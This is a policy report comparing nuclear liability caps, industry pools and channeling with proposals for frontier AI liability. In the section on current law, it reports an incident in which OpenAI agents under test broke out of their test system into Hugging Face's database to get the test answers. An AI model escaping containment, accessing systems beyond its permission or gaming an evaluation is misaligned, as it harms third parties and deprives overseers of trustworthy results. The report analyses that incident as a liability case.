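# Nuclear-style liability caps and channeling as a model for frontier AI

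## How nuclear liability law works

Nuclear liability law determines who pays, and how much, when an accident at a nuclear plant harms people or property outside it. The United States passed the first such law, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, and two international conventions followed within six years. These laws depart from ordinary accident law in broadly the same way. They make the company that runs the reactor liable for the harm, require it to carry insurance, and limit what it can owe. Losses too large for one company's insurance fall on the rest of the industry or on the state. Several authors now propose a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, while critics reply that it would subsidize risk. Both sides use the nuclear example to support their arguments.

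### Ordinary accident law and very large losses

Tort law lets someone harmed in an accident sue whoever caused it. If the claim succeeds, the court awards damages, a sum meant to return the victim, as far as money can, to their position before the accident.

Most claims rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant took less care than the law required and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove a lack of care. A company that blasts rock beside a town must pay for the windows it breaks, however careful it was, but the townspeople must still prove that the blast broke them and how much the damage cost.

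Damages compensate victims, and the prospect of paying them also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This holds only if the firm can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes, and a large enough accident would make almost any company judgment-proof.

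Suppose a hypothetical firm worth $1 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year. Bankruptcy limits the firm's losses to $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and victims of an accident would recover 2% of their losses. A safety system that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would reduce expected harm to the public by $25 million a year but the firm's expected loss by only $500,000, so the firm would reject it on financial grounds alone.

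Compulsory insurance helps with the second half of that problem, since an insurer can pay when the firm cannot. It also creates moral hazard, meaning the firm may take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Insurers usually limit moral hazard by inspecting their customers and charging the careless more. This works best with many customers and a long record of claims, and nuclear power offered neither. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress prepared for the federal reactor regulator, that insurers faced a possible catastrophe, had little basis for prediction, could spread the risk over very few reactors and collected little premium income.

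### From the 1957 bargain to the industry pool

American law treated atomic energy as a government monopoly until 1954, when Congress opened it to private companies under federal license. In 1956 and 1957, utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would stay out unless it limited their liability. Congress believed them, although they had an obvious interest in saying so.

The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957, with two declared aims: to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat of ruinous claims that was keeping private firms away. A reactor operator had to buy $60 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers would sell. The government promised to pay the next $500 million of claims, or 89 percent of the combined total. Such a promise to pay claims that would otherwise fall on the liable party is called an indemnification. Congress made the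 combined $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars) a liability cap, a legal limit on what all claimants together could recover for one incident.

Over the next 25 years, Congress shifted that burden to the industry. A 1965 amendment cut the government's share by one dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. By 1975 insurers were offering $125 million, which left the government covering $435 million, according to a White House memorandum in the Ford Library.

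The larger change came with the amendments of December 1975, which created the retrospective premium. Unlike an ordinary premium, which is due every year, a retrospective premium is due only after some reactor in the industry has an accident too big for its own insurance. Every operator of a large reactor then owes one, including operators who had nothing to do with the accident. Congress set the premium at up to $5 million per reactor and left the $560 million cap unchanged, so each newly licensed reactor reduced the government's indemnity by another $5 million. When the regulator licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the premiums came to $400 million. Together with the $160 million of available insurance, they equaled the cap, which reduced the government's indemnity for large reactors to zero.

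| Year | Private insurance | Retrospective premiums | Government indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1975, before the switch | $125 million | none | $435 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million (63 reactors × $5 million) | $105 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million (80 reactors × $5 million) | none | $560 million |
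| 1988 | $200 million | $7.14 billion | none | $7.34 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion, with surcharge | none | $16.3 billion |

The taxpayer's exposure ended without a single large payout, as admirers of the scheme point out, but inflation accounts for much of the decline. Congress never raised the $560 million cap between 1957 and 1982, and by the inflation adjustments that Arceneaux and colleagues give, its value fell from about $5 billion to $1.48 billion. The industry therefore took over a commitment worth some 70 percent less than the original.

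Congress fixed this in 1988 by raising the retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, tying it to inflation, and adding a surcharge of up to 5 percent for accidents that exhaust the pool. The cap rose to $7.34 billion. The same amendments let defendants move every suit over a nuclear accident into one federal court, because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had produced more than 150 separate cases. In 2005 Congress raised the premium again, to $95.8 million, and extended the Act through 2025.

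The total liability cap fell in real terms even though the premium was indexed, because the total also depends on how many reactors pay it. The 1988 cap was worth $15.9 billion in 2019 dollars. By October 2020, operators had closed enough plants to reduce the cap to $13.4 billion.

Congress last extended the Price-Anderson Act in 2024, by 40 years, to December 31, 2065. That date affects only whether newly licensed reactors can enter the scheme, and reactors already covered keep their coverage for as long as they operate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

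### What each layer pays today

As of July 2025, the owner of each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. This primary layer pays first. The requirement applies per site, so a plant with three reactors buys one $500 million policy. The required amount was $450 million until January 1, 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

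If an accident does more damage than that, each operator owes up to about $158 million for every large reactor it has in the scheme. There are 95 of these, 94 in operation and one retired unit at San Onofre in California that still participates. The arithmetic is short:

- 95 reactors × $158 million = $15.0 billion in retrospective premiums
- $15.0 billion + $500 million of primary insurance = $15.5 billion
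- With the 5 percent surcharge, each reactor owes $165.9 million, and the total comes to about $16.3 billion

The $15 billion consists of promises to pay, not money held in a fund. Nobody has yet had to keep those promises, because no American accident has cost more than the primary layer covers.

Suppose an accident at one plant caused $6 billion of damage. The plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million. The remaining $5.5 billion would be split equally across 95 reactors, or about $58 million each. The operator of the failed plant would owe the same amount per reactor as every other operator.

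The money would also arrive slowly. To keep one accident from bankrupting the industry, the Act limits what an operator must pay in any year to $24.7 million per reactor, or about $2.3 billion across all 95. Collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the NRC can ask Congress for the missing money or borrow it from the Treasury, and later premiums repay the advance with interest. If an operator cannot pay its share, the NRC may pay it and take a lien on the plant. Taxpayers therefore still carry some credit risk on the pool, even though they no longer insure the accident.

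Neither operators nor their neighbors can shift the loss elsewhere, because every property and liability policy sold in the United States excludes nuclear accidents. A family with a contaminated house cannot claim on its home insurance. The scheme covers injury, illness, death, property damage and the living costs of people who evacuate. It does not cover damage to the plant itself, for which the NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance.

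The 1957 design still applies to smaller facilities. Operators of reactors under 100 megawatts don't join the industry pool. They buy a modest insurance policy, and the government covers liability above it, up to the old limit of $560 million. For university research reactors, the government covers liability above $250,000. Companies that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy have the most generous terms, since the department covers their entire liability up to $16.6 billion.

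### Legal and economic channeling

One company designs a reactor, others supply the pumps and valves, and contractors maintain it. Under ordinary law, victims of an accident could sue all of them, so each would need its own insurance against the same event. Channeling directs all the liability for an accident, or the cost of that liability, to one party, which in nuclear law is the operator.

Channeling takes two forms. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 use legal channeling, under which victims can sue only the operator. Both treaties apply the same principles to nuclear material in transit, according to the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's trade body. The Price-Anderson Act in the United States uses what the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brief Historical Context* calls economic channeling. Victims may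 sue anyone they could have sued before the Act, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay whatever the court awards.

If a nuclear plant's pump fails because its manufacturer machined it badly, a resident in a country that follows the Paris Convention has no legal claim against the manufacturer. In the United States, the resident can sue. The court can hold the manufacturer liable for the bad machining, and the operator's coverage then pays the award. Insurers call this omnibus coverage because it extends to anyone found liable. After Three Mile Island, it protected the plant's owners and every company that had supplied design, engineering, maintenance or equipment. One cap covers all the defendants together, so a victim gains no extra money by suing more of them.

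The resident receives the same compensation under economic and legal channeling. Under economic channeling, the manufacturer does not pay the damages but can still be sued, which brings publicity and forced disclosure of documents. Legal channeling prevents the lawsuit as well, removing most of what accident law could do to make a supplier careful.

Channeling determines who pays, but not whether victims must prove fault. In 1966 Congress provided for operators to give up their usual defenses, but only after the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a finding that there was a substantial release and substantial damage offsite. Claimants then have to prove their injury, its cost and its cause, but not fault. The American Academy simplifies this arrangement when it describes the American system as a bargain in which operators accept strict liability in return for a limit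 on it. Without a declaration, state law governs. Arceneaux and colleagues report that almost every state has adopted strict liability on its own, but most federal courts still ask whether the plaintiff's exposure exceeded the radiation limits in federal regulations. Someone harmed by a smaller release can therefore lose if their exposure was within those limits.

### Above the cap

Once claims pass the cap, victims have no right to more from anyone. What they have is a commitment by Congress to look at the matter. The U.S. Code lays down the steps:

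1. A federal court finds that claims from the accident may exceed the cap. From then on insurers and operators may pay out no more than 15 percent of it, about $2.4 billion at present, without the court's approval.
2. The NRC proposes a plan for sharing out what remains, with priorities among claimants and money held back for illnesses that appear years later.
3. Within 90 days of the court's finding, the President sends Congress an estimate of the excess damage, possible sources of money and at least one plan for full compensation.
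4. The Senate considers the plan under rules that limit debate to ten hours.

Under the Act, Congress "will" take whatever action it determines to be necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". The NRC paraphrases this promise more cautiously, as a commitment to determine whether further relief is required. That caution is warranted because the Act sets no money aside and names no source for it. If Congress voted the victims nothing, they would have no remedy under the Act.

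The cap limits operators' liability in court, but Congress could still make them pay more after a disaster. The Act expressly preserves Congress's power to levy a new charge on reactor licensees to cover damages above the cap.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor organization and 40 people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas asked a federal court to strike down the cap. The district court ruled in their favor. It held that the $560 million cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, that the Act encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and that victims received nothing in exchange for the rights they lost. It added that the Act unfairly placed the cost of nuclear power on people who happened to live near an accident.

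The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in June 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* The outcome depended largely on the test it chose. Chief Justice Burger classed the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which American courts presume constitutional unless a challenger shows that the legislature acted arbitrarily and irrationally. The Court found that encouraging private companies to build reactors was a rational purpose and that limiting their liability was a rational way to pursue it.

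Burger conceded that any figure for the cap would be arbitrary, because nobody could calculate the right one. He considered the figure tolerable because an accident with damages above it was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. That reasoning relies heavily on an unfunded promise and depends on the probability being as low as everyone assumed.

Burger argued that the cap would not weaken safety, for two reasons. It left the government's demanding process for licensing reactors unchanged, and a utility that had an accident would probably bear the largest losses itself, perhaps to the point of bankruptcy. The licensing argument is the stronger one. Fear of bankruptcy deters only up to the value of the company, since owners who lose everything in a $5 billion accident lose no more in a $50 billion one, which is the judgment-proof problem again. A legislature that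 capped liability in an industry without strict licensing could rely only on the weaker argument about bankruptcy.

The Court compared what victims received in exchange with their realistic alternative, which was to sue a utility or parts maker that might run out of money early. It found that the Act's assured $560 million, waiver of defenses and commitment from Congress were "a fair and reasonable substitute" for such a lawsuit. It briefly rejected the unfairness claim, reasoning that the goal of encouraging nuclear power justified treating these victims differently from others.

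No justice dissented, but only six, including Burger, joined his opinion. The other three agreed with the result because they thought the lower court should never have heard the case. If an accident destroyed someone's property and the cap prevented full recovery, the owner might argue that the government had taken the property and owed them its value under the Fifth Amendment. The Court held that the Act leaves the owner free to sue the government, but declined to decide whether the suit would succeed.

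## What has been proposed for AI, and the law it would replace

The United States has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act for frontier developers. Anyone harmed by an AI system has to rely on ordinary accident law, and courts have barely begun to work out how that law applies to software that acts on its own. Several members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. Other proposals, mostly from researchers, would borrow parts of nuclear law: compulsory insurance, shared losses, government cover and, in one case, a cap on liability.

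### The law that applies now

Someone harmed by an AI system would usually sue the developer or the deployer (the business or person that put the model to use) for negligence. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show how much care the law requires of them, or who pays when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, does damage. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the developer's training and the user's instructions both shape what an agent does.

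A second route is product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Courts and legislatures built it around physical goods. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, argues in a model bill for state legislatures that product liability has given inconsistent results for software and AI. The institute is arguing for new law, but the legal experts in Eastland's article also doubt that existing product law is strong enough.

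A third possibility is strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, meaning those that stay dangerous even when people take proper care. Under this rule, American courts make a blasting company pay for broken windows however careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because some of its risk to digital infrastructure cannot be removed. If courts agreed, developers would be strictly liable without any new statute.

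An incident in July 2026 shows how the choice of liability rule affects what an injured company must prove. OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke out of the test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents were responsible, according to press reports that Porcaro cites. In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI ran or monitored the test carelessly, and the delay would help its case. A product liability claim would be a poor fit because the agents were being used in OpenAI's own test, not by a customer. Under Porcaro's rule, Hugging Face would need to prove only that the agents caused its loss and the amount of that loss.

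Developers routinely use contracts to limit what the businesses that deploy their AI can claim from them, which leaves those businesses with the rest of the loss, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. These limits act as private liability caps, but they bind only the companies that sign them. A third party whose systems an AI agent damages can still sue the developer for the full amount.

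A developer held liable might still be unable to pay. According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance reportedly has a limit of about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own balance sheet. For a loss in the tens of billions of dollars, victims would rely almost entirely on the developer's own assets.

### Washington's position in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, both argue that it would work better. On October 9 the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences if they failed to.

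Bessent has also opposed immunity, telling the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the government should not give AI labs the liability exemption he said they were requesting, as Bracken reported in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he repeated this in a television interview the following week and blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach. The Treasury's position doesn't bind Congress, which would have to pass any federal exemption.

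The labs may not have asked for what Bessent refused. Bracken mentions two requests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a narrow federal waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry works toward voluntary standards. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, and only that request concerns what victims could recover.

Under a nuclear-style cap, the operator still pays up to the limit, so the cap is not immunity either. Bessent's objection that the government could not absolve the labs and take responsibility itself applies more directly to indemnification. Congress did roughly that in 1957, when it agreed to indemnify a reactor operator for the first $500 million of liability above its insurance.

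Most of the recent liability proposals in Congress would widen developers' exposure:

- **Hawley–Murphy bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under criminal as well as civil law, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).
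- **CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline on November 19, described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft on December 2. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

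An earlier Senate bill, the RISE Act, instead offered developers a safe harbor from some lawsuits if they published details of their models, VentureBeat reported.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a general rule for accidents. The Hugging Face breach would be an easy case under it, since nobody appears to have wanted the agents to break in. Misuse is harder because the rule's reach depends heavily on whose intention counts. If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and it does, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not.

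### Trout's proposal: strict, exclusive and limited liability

The closest adaptation of nuclear law is *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), a short workshop paper by an independent researcher with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. It proposes a special regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability to third parties for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited, and the developer would have to insure against it. The regime would cover risks that are catastrophic but still insurable.

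Trout would make developers strictly liable, so they would lose most defenses based on their own care or the claimant's conduct. They could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Trout's main reason is that developers can usually prevent such harm most cheaply. He cites economic studies in which deployers become less able to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or when developers know more about the system than deployers do. He also argues that strict liability is fair because developers would impose a far greater risk on their victims than the victims impose on them.

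Liability would be exclusive to the developer, as under the legal channeling of the Paris Convention. If victims could also sue the cloud provider, the chip maker and the deployer, a single event could trigger all their insurance policies. Trout argues that having one liable party cuts litigation and reduces insurers' total exposure, which lowers premiums and lets insurers commit more money to the industry. He presents this as the nuclear model, but American nuclear law uses the milder economic channeling.

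Trout argues that limiting liability need not encourage carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what any firm can lose. By this argument, a cap set well above the firm's resources, with compulsory insurance up to that level, would make the firm answer for more than it does now.

Without insurance, the hypothetical $1 billion firm with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm rejected a $5 million safety system that would halve the risk. If it had to carry insurance up to a $20 billion liability cap, its premium would be $20 million a year, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. The safety system would cut that to $10 million, so the firm would buy it. With a $1 billion cap, the system would save only $500,000 in premiums, and the firm would reject it again. The result also depends on the insurer noticing the safety system and lowering the premium, which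 is hard to count on for a risk with no claims record.

Trout gives three further arguments for a cap. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without one. He also thinks raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. Finally, he argues that frontier AI's benefits to the public justify keeping premiums affordable.

The second of these is a conjecture, and he offers $200 billion as an illustration, not a recommended cap. The figure still illustrates the difficulty of setting one, since it is about 12 times the present nuclear cap and more than 600 times OpenAI's reported insurance. A cap has to be high enough to improve on bankruptcy and low enough for someone to insure, and for the largest developers there may be no figure that meets both conditions.

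**Compulsory insurance.** Trout gives four reasons for requiring it:

1. Developers are partly judgment-proof, so liability alone gives them too little reason for caution.
2. The developers that win the race for customers may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns a remote and uncertain cost into a bill that even an optimist has to pay.
3. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest firms would be the keenest to buy it, which would push up the price for everyone. A mandate prevents this and spreads the risk over more firms.
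4. Insurers would have reasons to act as private regulators.

He develops the fourth reason most. Insurers with no record of past losses would have to model how an AI catastrophe might happen and monitor their customers closely, as nuclear insurers do with specialist engineers. They would probably have to pool their resources to offer enough cover. With no competitors to free-ride on their spending, they could fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more cautious, finding that insurers can regulate only as far as tort law reaches and that they struggle with harms that are diffuse or can't be traced to a cause. Strict and exclusive liability would remove disputes over fault and over which company pays, but a victim would still have to prove that the model caused the loss.

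Trout doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation. This matters especially for a liability cap, because Chief Justice Burger's better defense of the nuclear cap depended on strict licensing.

The paper leaves out the retrospective premium, a central feature of current nuclear law. Trout relies on insurers acting together or on a mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers. His companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes government cover, priced by risk, for risks that private insurers cannot take on.

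### Stetler's three tiers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), a working paper submitted to a law journal, starts from the insurance market. Its precedents include nuclear power, federal terrorism insurance, crop insurance and medical malpractice. It proposes that frontier developers be required to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe. For rare extreme events, the federal government would back reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy against their own largest losses.

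Stetler's pool would cover routine losses and leave the catastrophic part to federally backed reinsurance, whereas the nuclear pool covers only the catastrophic part. If one developer caused $10 billion of harm, its competitors would owe large sums under the nuclear design, but much of the loss could fall to the government under Stetler's. Developers would therefore have less financial reason to worry about a reckless rival. Stetler's design also resembles the nuclear arrangement of 1957 more than the present one.

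Stetler also expects more from insurance than Trout does. He proposes it as an alternative to "brittle regulation or predictive licensing regimes". Safety practices would become conditions of coverage. His abstract mentions neither a cap nor channeling. Without a cap, taxpayers' exposure would be unlimited unless the government limited its reinsurance in some other way.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes private layers with government cover above them, and describes the top layer of Price-Anderson as government insurance. That has not been true for large reactors since 1982, so a funded government layer for AI would provide more than the nuclear industry now gets.

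### How much each proposal borrows

The table compares these plans with the two most developed proposals for wider liability, the SAFE AI Act and a second model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026). The Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A dash means that the summary or press account of a proposal doesn't mention that element.

| Proposal | Channeling | Cap | Industry pool | Government layer | Compulsory insurance |
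|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, large reactors | Cost only | $16.3 billion | Yes, for large accidents | Unfunded promise | Yes |
| Trout | Yes, developer alone liable | Yes, no figure set | No; joint insurers or a mutual | In companion paper | Yes |
| Stetler | — | — | Yes, for recurring losses | Federally backed reinsurance | Yes |
| CSIS | — | — | — | Layered backstop, prepared in advance | — |
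| SAFE AI Act draft | — | — | — | — | — |
| Future of Life Institute | No | — | — | — | — |

Like Trout's plan, the Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability, but it would not make that liability exclusive. According to the institute's one-page summary, the bill would preserve negligence, product liability and other existing claims, so victims could still sue a careless deployer. It would also void contracts that make others, such as deployers, cover a frontier developer's liability.

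State laws of this kind would also undermine a federal cap. If Congress limited a developer's liability to $20 billion but left state claims alone, victims of a $50 billion accident could sue for the other $30 billion under state law. A cap therefore has to override state law on the same harm. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act and the two other main frontier AI bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force.

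## Whether nuclear power needed a liability cap to grow

A liability cap leaves victims of the worst accidents without full compensation, so a legislature needs a good reason to adopt one. Congress adopted one in 1957 because it believed that private companies would not build reactors otherwise. The evidence supports the narrower claim that private companies, and especially their small suppliers, probably needed some protection from ruinous claims. A government can provide that protection without limiting what victims recover.

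### What the companies told Congress

The industry's position hardened over about two years, according to *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker. In 1954, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an accident could cost more than the entire assets of any contractor or insurer. He wanted companies to buy what insurance they could and the government to cover the rest.

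Others were less worried at first. Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison in New York, said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor. He thought the risk was three or four years away and expected insurers to find an answer by then. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked companies for their views that year. General Electric wanted legislation promptly, but Westinghouse, Detroit Edison and Yankee Atomic were unsure and willing to wait.

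By March 1956 Searing had changed his position. His company would build the reactor but would not put fuel in it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start building. McCune told Congress that he would recommend halting work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if the session ended without a suitable law.

Insurers formed three syndicates and expected to offer $60 million to $65 million in coverage per plant, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. This was still far below the AEC's worst-case estimates of property damage, which ran to hundreds of millions of dollars.

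### Why that testimony proves less than it seems to

The reactor makers and utilities stood to gain from the law they were asking for. In January 1956, AEC staff advised that the case for legislation would depend on whether the industry would go ahead without government cover, not on any new technical finding. Companies that wanted the cover therefore had to say they would stop without it.

That same month, a panel appointed by the Joint Committee and led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney reported that a lack of insurance could not hold up any substantial private project for another two or three years. Searing reversed his position two months later. The record fits two explanations. He may have learned how little insurers could offer, or he may have noticed that two members of Congress had just introduced liability bills.

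Even taken at face value, the testimony shows a need to protect companies, not a need to limit what victims could recover. The AEC's 1956 bill would have indemnified the industry without limit, protecting companies while letting victims claim in full. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive who led the Joint Committee, doubted that Congress would pass what he called "a blank check". His bill capped the government's share at $500 million and limited companies' liability to match. The cap therefore came more from concern about the federal budget than from reactor builders' demands.

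The government could also have built the plants. A bill sponsored by Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield would have directed the AEC to build and run several prototype reactors. The Senate passed it 49 to 40 in July 1956, but the House sent it back to committee, 203 to 191. President Eisenhower said he would have vetoed it, so it was further from becoming law than the narrow House vote suggests. Public ownership was still workable, and France's state-owned utility later built more than 50 reactors. At most, then, the testimony shows that *private* nuclear power needed protection.

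Holifield argued instead that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover a reactor, the public should not have to live beside it, and that early reactors belonged on isolated government sites. His argument is strong if insurers have seen a real danger, but weaker if they hold back only because they lack data, as was largely the case in 1956.

### The finding in *Duke Power*

The cap's defenders can also cite *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), in which Judge McMillan found that Duke Power's two plants would not have been under construction without the Price-Anderson Act. He also found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run them without it. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling on the cap a year later but accepted this finding.

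McMillan needed the finding to hear the case, because anyone who challenges a law in an American federal court must show that the law causes them some injury. The neighbors who wanted to abolish the cap therefore had to argue that it made the plants possible, while Duke, which wanted to keep the cap, had a reason to play down its importance.

Duke's vice president, W. S. Lee, testified that he would recommend building even without the Act. He was less sure that investors and suppliers would go along, and several firms had already told him that they would not supply Duke without it. Industry statements to Congress in 1975 described the same problem:

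- Ingersoll-Rand, which supplied key plant components, said it would have to withdraw if nobody limited its liability.
- Fred R. Rippy, Inc., a maker of very small parts, said it would probably stop bidding for nuclear work, although it believed it was the only supplier of its parts.
- One of Duke's major suppliers had proposed a contract that would end if the Act lapsed, with Duke paying its costs plus a reasonable profit.

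The contract is better evidence than the statements, because a supplier has to bargain for such a term. Still, the term was a fairly easy precaution against an event that might never happen. A discussion paper from the industry's own trade association, however, reported that some utilities would keep ordering reactors without the Act.

By the 1970s, the most convincing evidence that nuclear power needed a liability cap concerned firms that earned little from nuclear work but could lose everything in an accident. Legal channeling alone removes this risk completely. Economic channeling, the American method, removes it only when combined with a cap, because otherwise a pump maker would owe any damages beyond the operator's coverage.

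The judicial finding is also narrower than it sounds. McMillan acknowledged that "insurance or other security" might have existed without the Act. The defendants argued that the government would otherwise have built the plants itself, but Burger dismissed this as speculation because private companies were in fact running them. An appeals court normally accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. The finding was enough to let the lawsuit proceed, but it adds little independent support because it rested largely on the same industry testimony.

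### What happened once the cap was in place

Congress wrote the 1957 Act to last ten years because it expected insurers to offer more cover as they gained experience. In 1975 it extended the Act to August 1987, according to the White House memorandum in the Ford Library, and it has renewed the Act ever since. Insurers' cover has not grown in real terms. The $60 million of private cover that the Act required in 1957 was worth about $540 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $500 million required today. A young industry given a temporary cap is likely to ask for its renewal.

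American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, then none for almost three decades. They never finished any of the reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978. The liability cap was in force throughout, so it was not enough to keep the industry growing. Electricity demand had slowed, construction costs had risen and capital was expensive. Industry witnesses were already complaining in 1975 that new plants were hard to finance.

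Neither the earlier boom nor the collapse shows whether nuclear power needed the cap. An industry that needs liability protection can still collapse if it can't get affordable loans. The boom may have depended on other support, since the cap arrived together with government indemnity and protection for suppliers, while the AEC was also leasing fuel to reactor owners, paying for safety research and supporting demonstration plants.

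### Countries that chose differently

Other countries separated liability caps from supplier protection. Japan, Germany and Switzerland came to impose unlimited liability on operators while shielding suppliers from victims' claims. From 2010 to 2025, India capped the operator's liability but left suppliers exposed.

| Country and period | Operator's liability | Suppliers | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
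| United States, from 1957 | Capped | Covered by the operator's insurance and the pool | Rapid growth, then collapse after 1973 |
| Japan, from the early 1960s | Unlimited | Shielded | 54 reactors in service by early 2011 |
| Germany, from 1985 | Unlimited | Shielded | Finished plants already under way, started none |
| Switzerland, from 1984 | Unlimited | Shielded | Finished one plant, started none |
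| India, 2010 to 2025 | Capped | Exposed to claims from the operator | State program continued, most foreign projects stalled |

Germany and Switzerland both had liability caps while they were building most of their reactors, and removed them near the end of that period. German utilities began their last three plants in 1982, three years before liability became unlimited. Switzerland's fifth and last reactor was almost complete when the law removing its cap took effect. These cases show that existing plants can operate without a cap, but not that companies would have started building them without one.

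Japan is the better test because it imposed unlimited liability at the start of its commercial program and went on to build one of the largest reactor fleets in the world. However, its private utilities were regional monopolies that could recover their costs from customers, and the liability law provided for government help if an accident cost more than an operator's required insurance. Japan's experience is good evidence that private companies will build without a cap when suppliers are shielded from liability and the state is likely to step in, but it doesn't show whether they would build without either protection.

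### India's experiment with supplier liability

India's 2010 law capped the liability of a large plant's operator at 15 billion rupees. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains that the law let an operator that had paid victims seek the money back from its suppliers in certain cases, including when defective equipment caused the accident or when a contract allowed such a claim.

Foreign equipment makers regarded the risk as commercially unviable, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*. In 2015 the Obama administration tried to work around the problem with an insurance pool, but it attracted little support because companies worried about the cost of the insurance and the liability that remained. The operator's cap did little to reassure suppliers, because an amount that is modest for a national program can still far exceed a supplier's profit on its contract.

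India therefore helps test the American testimony of 1975, in which suppliers said they would leave if they were exposed to liability. Many suppliers did stay away from India, but Russia's state-owned Rosatom began work on four more reactors at Kudankulam under the 2010 law. India also let only two state-owned companies own and operate plants (World Nuclear News, *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*) and barred direct foreign investment in them. Nobody can say how much of the slow growth came from liability and how much from the state monopoly.

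The replacement law, the SHANTI Act, received presidential assent on December 20, 2025. It removes the operator's right to recover from suppliers unless their contract provides for it. It also raises the cap for the largest plants to 30 billion rupees, according to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), and keeps the central government liable for a further amount above that.

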